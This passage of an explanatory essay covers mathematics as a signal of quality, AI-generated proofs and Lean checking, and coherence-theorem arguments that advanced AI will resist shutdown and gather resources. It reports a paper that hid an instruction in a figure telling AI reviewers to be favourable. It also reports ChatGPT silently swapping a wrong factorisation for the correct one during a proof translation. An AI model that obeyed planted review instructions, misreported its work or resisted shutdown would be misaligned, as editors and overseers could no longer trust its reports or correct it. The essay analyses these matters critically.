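| Taking difficulty itself as a sign of quality | A text with no equation gets higher ratings in a font that is hard to read | Fonts and facial expressions |
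| Judging by ease alone | Every equation lowers ratings, and the unreadable one lowers them most | Long words and fonts |

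## When it is reasonable to be impressed by mathematics

Readers who can't check a paper's equations may still be making a sensible guess when they treat notation as a sign of serious work. If good papers contain equations more often than weak ones, an equation is a reason to think somewhat better of a paper. Eriksson's participants could have reasoned this way, but the equation they saw was an unreliable sign of quality because he had added it himself without telling them.

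### How much an equation can tell a reader

Suppose that 40% of papers are good, and that equations appear in 30% of the good papers and 15% of the weak ones. Out of 1,000 papers, 400 are good and 120 of those have an equation. The other 600 are weak and 90 of those have one. So 210 papers have an equation, and 120 of them are good:

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{equation})=\frac{0.40\times0.30}{0.40\times0.30+0.60\times0.15}=\frac{0.12}{0.21}\approx 57\%.$$

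If weak papers had equations as often as good ones, 180 of the 600 weak papers would have one, and the chance that a paper with an equation is good would stay at 120/300, or 40%. With the original figures, only 280 of the 790 papers without an equation, or 35%, are good, so anyone who gives a paper credit for having an equation should also mark a paper down slightly for lacking one.

Modest assumptions can justify a rise like the one Eriksson found. If a good paper deserves 75 points and a weak one 55, a reader with these figures should give about 66.4 points to a paper with an equation and 62.1 to a paper without one. The gap is 4.3 points, compared with Eriksson's average of 4.7. The inputs are invented, so the close match is luck, but a reader who adds a few points for an equation isn't necessarily being foolish.

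It is less clear that good papers contain more equations, partly because the answer depends on which papers are being compared. Imagine two fields with 100 papers each. In the first, half the papers have an equation, regardless of quality. In the second, one in twenty does.

| Field | Good papers | Weak papers | Good papers with an equation | Weak papers with an equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
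| Verbal | 20 | 80 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 80 | 120 | 31 | 24 |

Across both fields, an equation raises the chance that a paper is good from 40% to 56% (31 of 55), but only because the paper then probably comes from the mathematical field. A reader who already knows the field learns nothing more about the paper's quality from the equation, since 60% of papers in the mathematical field are good with or without one. Eriksson's participants could see that they were reading social science, so patterns in physics papers should not have affected their judgments.

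In the citation studies in biology and physics, papers with more equations had fewer citations. This doesn't support the argument, but it doesn't refute it either, because citations are a poor measure of quality if people avoid papers that take a long time to read.

A careful reader can notice that the equation doesn't belong without doing any algebra, so it is also too strong to say that the reader can't check it. If, for example, 1% of good papers and 2% of weak ones contain an unexplained equation about something else, noticing one should lower the reader's estimate of the chance that the paper is good from 40% to 25%. Eriksson's equation could therefore reasonably raise a hurried reader's rating and lower a careful reader's.

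### Why faking has to be costly or risky

If equations impress people, researchers with weak papers have a reason to add them. Equations remain a sign of quality only if something discourages these researchers more than those with good papers. They might lack the skills to produce convincing mathematics, or other people might check their mathematics and expose them.

Let b be what an author gains by impressing readers, c the cost of producing fake but plausible mathematics, q the chance that somebody checks it, and L the loss from being caught. Faking pays if

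$$(1-q)\,b > c+qL.$$

If an author gains b = 10 from an undetected fake, spends c = 2 in effort and loses L = 50 when caught, faking is worthwhile as long as the chance of being caught, q, is below about 13%. If faking takes no effort, the threshold rises to about 17%, so easy fakes require more checking. They are also likely to get less, because easier faking can increase the number of submissions. Reviewers with time to check 20 papers can cover 20% of 100 submissions but only 4% of 500.

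Most readers never check anything themselves. They rely on the fear of being caught, and so on other people's willingness to do tedious work.

### Romer's charge against economists

Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, argued that this protection was failing in economics. He compared the problem to the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average gets worse. Romer expected economists who had wasted enough time on empty mathematics to stop taking any mathematics seriously. Authors would then have no reason to do the hard work of producing real theory, and only empty mathematics would remain.

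Romer's test is whether words, symbols and observations connect tightly. Robert Solow's 1956 growth theory passes because "capital" corresponds both to a variable in the equations and to machines and entries in national accounts. Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott's 2010 paper fails. It adds an input to production called "location", which has no unit of measurement, and assumes that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer questions this assumption by asking whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as a 5-year-old.

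His most mathematical example is a 2014 paper by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll. Their model produces lasting growth at a rate γ from an assumption about knowledge that is hard to justify. They offered an alternative that they called observationally equivalent, in which new knowledge arrives at a very low rate β. Each economy of this kind does reach the growth rate γ eventually, but the lower β is, the longer it takes. If g is the growth rate at date T, the order of the two limits matters:

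$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\Big(\lim_{T\to\infty} g\Big)=\gamma,\qquad \lim_{T\to\infty}\Big(\lim_{\beta\to 0} g\Big)=0.$$

Lucas and Moll used the first. But anyone observing an economy does so on a particular date, and on any given date an economy with a low enough β is hardly growing. Romer writes that he and others told them this, but that they kept the claim and a leading journal published it.

He also describes a slip in a 2009 paper by Lucas. A proof there requires α/γ to be less than 1, but the same page gives γ = αγ/(γ+δ), with all the quantities positive. Dividing by γ and rearranging gives α = γ + δ, so α/γ is greater than 1. Romer doesn't count this mistake as mathiness and says that anyone who does mathematics makes such mistakes. He is worried that no colleague, reviewer or editor caught it before publication, which made q in the inequality above look very low.

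Romer's evidence comes from a handful of papers he chose himself, and he has a stake in the dispute. He helped develop the rival approach to growth theory, and most of his targets oppose it. Economists also disagree about which work misuses mathematics. Romer had followed Per Krusell and Tony Smith in criticising the theory in Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman's work on wealth. The economist Brad DeLong replied, in Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, that the mathiness was in Krusell and Smith's own paper. If specialists can't agree on which side is misusing algebra, outsiders have little hope of working it out by reading the equations.

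Romer's account also implies that specialists will lose respect for mathematics first, because they learn to be suspicious when they work through a model and find it empty. People who never work through one may go on being impressed long afterward.

### Machine learning since 2018

Lipton and Steinhardt made a similar charge against machine-learning papers in 2018. They thought reviewers' taste for technical novelty might encourage needlessly complex models and fancy mathematics. When a paper doesn't make clear how its prose and theory are related, vague definitions can hide problems in the theory, and the theory can make weak prose look deep. Lipton and Steinhardt speculated that these habits were becoming more common.

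More recent work has looked at mistakes, which are easier to count. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a systematic attempt to use a language model to find errors in published AI papers. The work was motivated by the concern that reviewers are overworked and that even conscientious ones can miss subtle mathematical errors, which later papers may build on. This is relevant to how often anyone checks the mathematics, but less so to Lipton and Steinhardt's main complaint, because a theorem inserted only to impress can be correct.

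### What a formal statement exposes

Neither Romer nor Lipton and Steinhardt object to mathematics itself. Romer thinks Michele Boldrin and David Levine, two of the economists he criticises, would have caught a false claim if they had written out the argument formally instead of asserting the claim in words. Paul Samuelson defended mathematical economics on similar grounds in the 1940s. According to Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics*, he thought forcing essentially mathematical ideas into prose took "mental gymnastics of a peculiarly depraved type".

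One of Romer's examples shows what he means. Lucas wrote that knowledge embodied in machines and other physical capital cannot sustain growth by itself. In Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate*, DeLong explains that this holds only in models where the return on such capital eventually drops to zero. A simple model makes the hidden assumption visible. Let output be $AK^a$, where K is the amount of capital, and suppose that people invest a fraction s of output while a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year. Capital then grows at the rate

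$$sAK^{a-1}-\delta.$$

If a is less than 1, the first term shrinks as capital accumulates until growth stops. If a equals 1, the growth rate is sA − δ however much capital there is. With s = 0.2, A = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, growth stays at 5% a year forever. The English sentence lets a writer avoid choosing a value for a, but anyone using the equation has to choose one, and a critic can then ask why that value is right.

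Lipton and Steinhardt give an example from machine learning. A paper claimed that in problems with very many dimensions, the low points where training might get stuck are likely to be almost as good as the best one. This could mean that the gap between them and the best one vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, or only that it is small in typical cases. Lipton and Steinhardt thought the paper meant at least partly the second, but that a formal statement would have made this clearer.

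All this mainly helps people who can read the formal version. Lay readers benefit indirectly, because a precise claim gives qualified critics something definite to attack. Lay readers therefore learn more from finding out that such critics have examined an argument, and what they found, than from knowing that it contains equations. Even expert scrutiny doesn't guarantee that mistakes get corrected, as the Lucas and Moll paper shows.

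### Language models and the price of a proof

Until recently, several pages of plausible mathematics were at least evidence that the author had some training. Language models have made such pages easy to produce. According to a New York Times article excerpted in *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (Currier, 2026), journal editors complain of a flood of AI-generated papers and proofs that look plausible but contain errors that even mathematicians struggle to spot. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reported that the best results were improving but came alongside a lot of garbage.

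Checking mathematics hasn't become easier as quickly as producing it has. When OpenAI released its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), it acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Reviewers can ask a language model for help, but authors have found ways to exploit that. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published paper with an instruction telling AI reviewers to be favourable, hidden in a figure in tiny type that matched the graph's colours.

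People who work with these systems can also overestimate them. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and some of his colleagues repeated the claim. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found real solutions that had already been published. The website that listed the problems called them open only because its owner didn't know of a solution.

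Machine-made mathematics can be valuable. Seven months later, OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of another Erdős conjecture, which has already inspired further work, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. But readers now have difficulty telling good results from bad ones, because both arrive in the same format and in large numbers.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and a typical result took the equivalent of three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. OpenAI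 also revised 14 others.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That would help with the calculation at the start of this section, because a reader who sees only the selected results can't tell how often the model writes a convincing proof of something false.

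Bad writing has also become harder to interpret. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee mentions a senior colleague who would have rejected one as a journal editor because he found it unintelligible. Experts have to filter their mail, and they used to be able to safely ignore an incomprehensible proof from a stranger. If Sutherland is right, they would now discard many correct theorems by doing so.

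### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs that a computer checks step by step. It is very hard to produce a false proof that Lean accepts, so a Lean proof could restore much of the signal of quality that was lost because notation is easy to produce. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection have a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

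According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician with a machine-checked proof needs to understand only the statement of the theorem. This saves a lot of work, but the check covers only what somebody wrote in Lean, which may differ from the argument in the paper.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a Lean proof can be valid even when the proof it was meant to translate is wrong. Their example uses the polynomial $x^3-x^2-x+1$, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factorised it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked for a Lean version. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT quietly used the correct factorisation, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$, and Lean accepted the result.

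Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. For example, the written paper states a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't verify it. OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*.

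They also argue in their preprint that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop), which no computer can solve. This general result doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. Their examples are better evidence of that, though there are few of them.

Even a perfect translation would leave open whether the theorem's assumptions hold of anything real. Lean could confirm the algebra behind the 2025 tariff formula in a moment without showing anything about exchange rates. The Navier–Stokes result has the same limitation. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

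$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f,$$

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure (divided by the density), ν its viscosity, and f any outside force, such as gravity. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can ever become infinitely fast at some point, which would mean that the equations had stopped describing real fluids. Most of them had in mind a fluid with no outside force.

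OpenAI's model found a case with a carefully designed force f. The official statement of the problem allows this, so mathematicians such as Luis Silvestre consider the prize problem settled. But, as Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, three other mathematicians soon showed that the method works only with a force unlike anything in nature. Silvestre says the main problem remains unsolved. No proof checker could have detected this mismatch between the theorem and what people wanted to know.

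A machine check can add little to an argument about the world when the argument's assumptions are doubtful. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that a proof is valid and, independently, a 30% chance that its assumptions hold. The chance that the argument is sound is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. If a computer verifies the proof, that chance rises to 30%. Evidence that raised the chance of the assumptions holding from 30% to 60% would instead have doubled it to 54%, even with the proof unchecked.

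## Coherence theorems and expected utility in arguments about AI risk

A well-known argument about advanced AI starts with a 1940s theorem that nobody seriously doubts. People disagree about whether AI systems will meet the theorem's assumptions and, if they do, whether its conclusion is alarming.

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless someone deliberately counteracts them. In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot, which he expected to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off, and to gather resources, because they help with almost any goal.

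Omohundro's reasoning depends on what he called the expected utility theorem. As he described it, an agent that doesn't behave as if it maximises expected utility can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. Rivals in a market or in nature exploit only the weaknesses they happen to find, but he argued that a self-improving AI would look for every possible weakness in itself and remove the ones that didn't take too many resources to fix.

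*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) explains the idea at greater length for non-specialists. It concludes that expected utility is the obvious framework for describing how an advanced machine intelligence will look to us if we can't see it running in circles.

With the steps written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. An agent whose choices break certain rules is open to exploitation.
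2. An agent whose choices obey those rules acts as if it maximises expected utility.
3. Sufficiently capable AI systems will avoid exploitation.
4. So they will act as if they maximise expected utility.
5. Agents that maximise expected utility are dangerous, because they tend to resist shutdown and gather resources.
6. So sufficiently capable AI systems will be dangerous unless somebody prevents it.

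Only step 2 is a theorem. Steps 1 and 3 together supply a bridging premise, that real AI systems will obey the rules. Step 5 is another bridging premise, and without it the conclusion in step 4 is no reason to worry. (Power-seeking theorems are an attempt to support step 5.)

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem in step 2 is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent that compares lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the four rules, or axioms. In words, they are:

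- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative is the same in both cases.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

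The theorem's conclusion is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y exactly when

$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)\;\ge\;\sum_i q_i\,u(x_i).$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that X and Y give to outcome $x_i$. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an orange is worth two apples to you and a plum is worth half an apple. Somebody offers to take one apple from you, flip a coin, and give you an orange if it lands heads or three plums if it lands tails. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, so you should take it.

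The agent does not have to do any such calculation. Yudkowsky also imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If the administrator succeeds, his spending will look as if he puts a consistent price on a life, even if he finds the idea repugnant. Suppose he takes every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved, rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and has none in between. Then a price of $510,000 per life describes his choices as well as a price of $590,000 does.

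The theorem also doesn't determine what the agent wants. An agent can satisfy the axioms whether it wants to cure diseases or spread them. Exploitation isn't part of the theorem either, so any claim about it needs a separate argument.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Money pumps are arguments that an agent's preferences should be coherent. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units. A trader offers to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, charging 1 unit each time. The agent accepts all three offers and ends with A and 7 units, and the trader can then repeat the same offers.

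A trader isn't necessary for the argument. In Omohundro's version, someone who prefers New York to Chicago, Memphis to New York, and Chicago to Memphis wastes time and energy driving between them.

The subtraction is right, but it assumes that the agent takes each offer without thinking about the next one. Suppose instead that the agent knows all three offers are coming, and that refusing one ends the trading. It can then work backwards. If it holds C, it will pay to get A, so swapping B for C really means swapping B for A and paying 2 units. Since it prefers B to A, it accepts the first offer and refuses the second. It ends with B and 9 units, which it prefers to what it started with. This pump therefore doesn't work on the agent, even though its preferences are still circular.

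Philosophers have designed cleverer money pumps for agents that look ahead. According to Thornley, a 2022 book by Johan Gustafsson contains money-pump arguments for each of the four axioms, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

Step 3 also needs a prediction about how AI systems will choose, whereas decision theorists typically use these arguments to defend the axioms as standards for how one ought to choose, as the textbook account in *Transitivity and completeness* explains. Accepting a standard doesn't guarantee following it, since many people have inconsistent preferences even though they agree that they shouldn't.

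The Allais paradox is the classic case, and Yudkowsky gives a version of it. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires

$$u(\$1\text{m})>0.9\,u(\$5\text{m}),$$

and the second requires 0.45 u($5m) > 0.5 u($1m), which is the same as

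$$0.9\,u(\$5\text{m})>u(\$1\text{m}).$$

No utility function is consistent with both preferences. Together they violate the independence axiom, because the second choice is a 50% chance of facing the first choice and a 50% chance of getting nothing.

To turn this into a money pump, Yudkowsky imagines a switch set to the $1 million option and a coin that decides whether you play. Before the flip, you pay a penny to move the switch to $5 million. If you get to play, you then face the first choice, so you pay another penny to move it back. Again, someone who foresaw this would keep the first penny. But they would have to accept the $1 million option, even if they would rather have committed to the $5 million one.

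### The theorems people cite

Thornley, a philosopher, wrote that people in AI safety had been discussing these arguments for about fifteen years and often cited "coherence theorems" without being clear which theorems they meant. He collected several such claims, including that any system either acts like a maximiser of expected utility or throws away resources. He checked the cited theorems and found none that proves this claim.

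| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit a utility function | Any link to exploitation |
| Dutch book theorems | Somebody whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led to accept bets that lose for certain | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any link to exploitation or preferences |
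| Complete class | A policy avoids being strictly worse than some alternative if and only if it maximises expected utility for suitable probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

The last is the closest to what the argument needs. Yudkowsky calls it the real argument for expected utility but admits that he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration. He also grants in a footnote that theorems require proofs and that the essay contains none. But his conclusion appeals to a large family of theorems that all point the same way, and a lay reader will probably remember those theorems better than the caveat in the footnote.

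The claim that "a theorem shows advanced AI will maximise expected utility" refers to a real theorem, but omits that the theorem assumes an agent that already obeys the axioms. Whether AI systems will obey them is the question at issue, and the case that they will rests on informal arguments about imaginary trades. Those arguments may be good, but a listener who takes them for part of the proof has no reason to examine them.

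One could try to repair the gap by using money pumps to establish completeness and transitivity, then applying the complete class theorem. That would be a respectable argument, but no stronger than the money-pump arguments it relies on.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts for the sake of argument that a very capable AI would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. His objection is to step 5. Take any rule for choosing actions at all, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Now define

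$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the rule picks } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows the rule scores 1 at every step, and any departure from it scores less. So every agent perfectly maximises some utility function, including a robot that only twitches. Nobody can money-pump the robot either, since it has no preferences for a trader to exploit. If all behaviour counts as maximising expected utility, knowing that an AI does so doesn't help us predict whether it will resist shutdown.

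The trick is to define utility over whole histories. If utility depended only on the state of the world at a given moment, driving in a circle would be a waste, because the driver would end up in the same place with less fuel. But a driver who cares about the whole journey may have enjoyed the ride. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, AI Impacts' reply to Shah, gives the example of someone who pays an airline to take them away and bring them home again. They have spent money to end up where they started, but they don't feel exploited.

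Shah doesn't think anybody would build the twitching robot. He points out that this is a fact about the people who build AI systems and can't be derived from a theorem about rational choice. Omohundro avoids the problem in his talk by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by acting in the world. That definition is reasonable, but it assumes from the start that intelligent systems have goals, so the theorem doesn't show that they do.

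*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The AI Impacts reply also argues for a connection, in the form of a pressure toward goal-directed behaviour. Such a pressure might act on an AI system that mostly tries to reduce a factory's costs but has some inconsistent habits that raise them. If the system or its developers remove the inconsistencies, it will pursue low costs more single-mindedly. This requires the system to care about costs already. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accordingly restricts the arguments to creatures whose own choices could thwart their preferences.

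*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, notes that the dominant way of training AI agents is reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward and so gives them an explicit objective. If the score depends on results, training will tend to remove behaviour that wastes resources by going in circles. This seems a much better reason to expect goal-directed AI than any theorem about preferences. Unlike a theorem, it depends on what developers reward and on what a system learns from the reward, which may not be the same thing. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

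### Agents that don't compare everything

Thornley's main objection is to step 1. He thinks an agent can break the completeness axiom without being open to exploitation.

The completeness axiom allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but it forbids what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two identical piles of ten dollar bills will pick the first pile if you add another bill to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may be unable to say which they prefer, and adding a dollar to the egg may not help. This second case is a preferential gap. Completeness sounds trivial because an agent that has to choose will choose something, even if it has such a gap.

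There is also a money pump for gaps in preferences. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between that and the album, so it may agree to swap them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then swap the album for the egg. It would end up with the egg but not the dollar, which is worse than what it started with.

Unlike in the circular case, nothing compelled the agent to make either swap. It can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley argues that this policy defeats every money pump for completeness and never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that it knows which trades are coming and can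 reason backwards from them.

The last two conditions are demanding. A comment under *Why Not Subagents?*, where the policy is called the Caprice Rule, discusses the worry that real agents are sometimes short-sighted. To avoid some money pumps, an agent has to notice in advance that a profitable pair of trades is available. An agent that often fails to notice might do better to fill the gaps in its preferences. But Thornley can fairly answer that the agent's problem is its poor foresight, which it could fix instead.

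*Why Not Subagents?* itself gives a more interesting reply. A market of traders, each with its own utility function, can be impossible to exploit even though the market as a whole has incomplete preferences. But the traders might gain by making contracts with each other. Suppose two traders can each veto any deal. In one deal the first trader would lose 1 unit and the second would gain 3, and in another the reverse would happen. They would veto both deals if they considered them separately, but each gains 2 units if they agree beforehand to accept both. Traders who keep making such agreements end up weighing their interests against each other at a consistent rate, and the market starts to behave like a single maximiser. An AI system with several competing goals might change in the same way. This is a plausible reason to expect pressure toward complete preferences, but the strength of that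 pressure depends on which deals come up and how easily the parts can bargain.

Completeness matters for safety because it affects whether an AI system would care about being shut down. A useful agent must prefer some plans to others. Suppose it prefers plan A+ to plan A and has no preference between A and shutdown. If its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between A and shutdown, so by transitivity it must prefer A+ to shutdown. It then has a reason to avoid shutdown whenever A+ is available. Thornley points out that completeness and transitivity therefore require the agent to have a preference between shutdown and at least one of the plans. An agent with a preferential gap could have no preference in either case, much like the person with the egg and the album.

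Thornley and Shah seem to contradict each other because they use "expected utility maximiser" differently. Thornley holds that an agent with incomplete preferences can't be one, and Shah that every agent is one. Shah lets utility depend on entire histories and infers it from behaviour, so the term fits Thornley's cautious agent as easily as the twitching robot. Thornley is concerned with preferences between particular things, such as eggs and albums. The coherence argument has a problem on either reading. If "acts as if it maximises expected utility" has Shah's meaning, step 4 is true but step 5 doesn't follow from it. If it has Thornley's, step 5 becomes more plausible, but money pumps don't establish step 4.

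### Whether AI systems will avoid exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales disputes the argument at three points in his paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*. According to Harris, who summarised the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Bales denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of an AI that did maximise it. The second and third denials largely overlap with the objections above. The first denial concerns step 3, which can sound too obvious to question.

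Making preferences consistent takes resources. If a quirk in an agent's preferences loses it 3 units of resources a year, and finding and fixing the quirk would use 100, a sensible agent may well leave it alone. Perfect consistency is also unattainable for most purposes. *Math for AI safety* considers the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback. An agent with 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps would have 10²⁰ plans to compare, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion plans a second.

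Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he thinks people wouldn't be clever enough to spot the failures that remain in a powerful AI. He may be right, but this supports only the weaker claim that the AI would look coherent to humans. Another AI system might still be able to exploit it.

Omohundro mentioned the $8 billion that people spend on self-improvement as an example of a force he regarded as almost unstoppable. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that many people have no such desire and should count as evidence against him. His claim could still hold if superintelligent AI systems had different motives from those people, or if those people would acquire the drives he describes on becoming superintelligent. Both are possible, but Omohundro's paper gives no real evidence for either. The case study also identifies a key assumption, that AI systems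 will want to restate their goals as a utility function.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) cites an experiment by Tak and colleagues (2026), who found that language models widely violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but obey them substantially better when they reason more before answering. He also cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who observed that inconsistent probabilities and circular preferences leave language models open to Dutch books and money pumps.

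These results are mixed evidence for step 3. They show that a system can be very useful, and sell well, without satisfying the axioms. But someone who believed the argument would have predicted the improvement with extra reasoning. That improvement doesn't show that the violations will disappear, or that the remaining preferences will be the kind that lead a system to resist shutdown.

Completeness is also hard to test. *Utility Engineering* (2025) defines a model's preferences as coherent if they are complete and transitive, and computes utilities for language models on that basis. Its definition of completeness allows only a preference for one option or indifference, which rules out a preferential gap. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the data for aligning AI systems with human values generally come from people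 who had to pick one of two options and couldn't answer that they were unable to compare them. A perfectly rational person can then appear irrational. The same goes for a language model that must always pick an answer. Researchers could look for gaps by slightly improving one option and asking again, as with the extra dollar and the egg. If the model was indifferent, it should now reliably choose the improved option.

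### Multiplying deaths by probabilities

Expected utility also appears in arguments about AI risk as plain arithmetic. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is

$$0.01\times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000=80{,}000{,}000.$$

If the chance is 0.01%, the expected number is 800,000. Both multiplications are correct, and the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the assumed probability. The 80 million figure contains no more evidence about AI than the 1% used to calculate it, even though it sounds like a finding.

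The disease calculation near the beginning also took probabilities as inputs, but doctors can measure how often a test catches the disease because many people with the disease have taken the test. Nobody has a sample of civilisations that built advanced AI, so an estimate of 1% has to rest on arguments about how AI systems will behave, such as the one in this section. The estimate can't be more reliable than those arguments.

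Coherence doesn't help to choose between estimates of extinction risk. Somebody who gives extinction a 1% chance and survival a 99% chance obeys the rules of probability, and so does somebody who says 0.01% and 99.99%. As Yudkowsky explains, coherence arguments first show that an agent needs something like probabilities, and only then can one ask what the numbers should be.

The rules do catch some mistakes. Yudkowsky's example with betting tickets is easy to adapt to forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that somebody builds AI more capable than people, a 70% chance of catastrophe if they do, and a 20% chance of both. The first two numbers imply 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% for the third, so they are high compared with it. If the forecaster will bet at all three probabilities, an opponent can take their money for certain. Using tickets that pay $1 if they win, the opponent sells the forecaster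 ten on the AI for $6 and ten on catastrophe given the AI for $7 (refunded if there is no such AI), and buys ten on both from the forecaster for $2.

The opponent then makes a profit whatever happens:

| What happens | Opponent's receipts | Opponent's payments | Opponent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such AI | $6 | $2 | $4 |
| The AI but no catastrophe | $6 + $7 | $2 + $10 | $1 |
| The AI and a catastrophe | $6 + $7 + $10 | $2 + $10 + $10 | $1 |

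So the forecaster has made a mistake, but the mathematics can't show which number is wrong. Raising the last one to 42% would remove the inconsistency, and so would lowering the middle one to about 33%.

The step from expected deaths to expected utility relies on another unstated assumption. In this calculation, a 1% chance of extinction means a 1% chance that everybody dies and a 99% chance that nobody does. Treating that gamble as exactly as bad as the certain death of 80 million people assumes that badness is proportional to the number of deaths. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't require this, just as it doesn't require $5 million to be worth five times as much as $1 million. Someone who thinks extinction is far more than 100 times as bad as 80 million deaths, because it would also prevent everything that might have come later, can satisfy all the axioms, and so can someone who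 disagrees.

The arithmetic is more useful for working out how much a disagreement matters. Suppose a reader thinks 0.01% is probably the right figure but gives a one-in-ten chance that the people who say 1% are right. The reader's overall probability should be

$$0.9\times 0.01\%+0.1\times 1\%=0.109\%,$$

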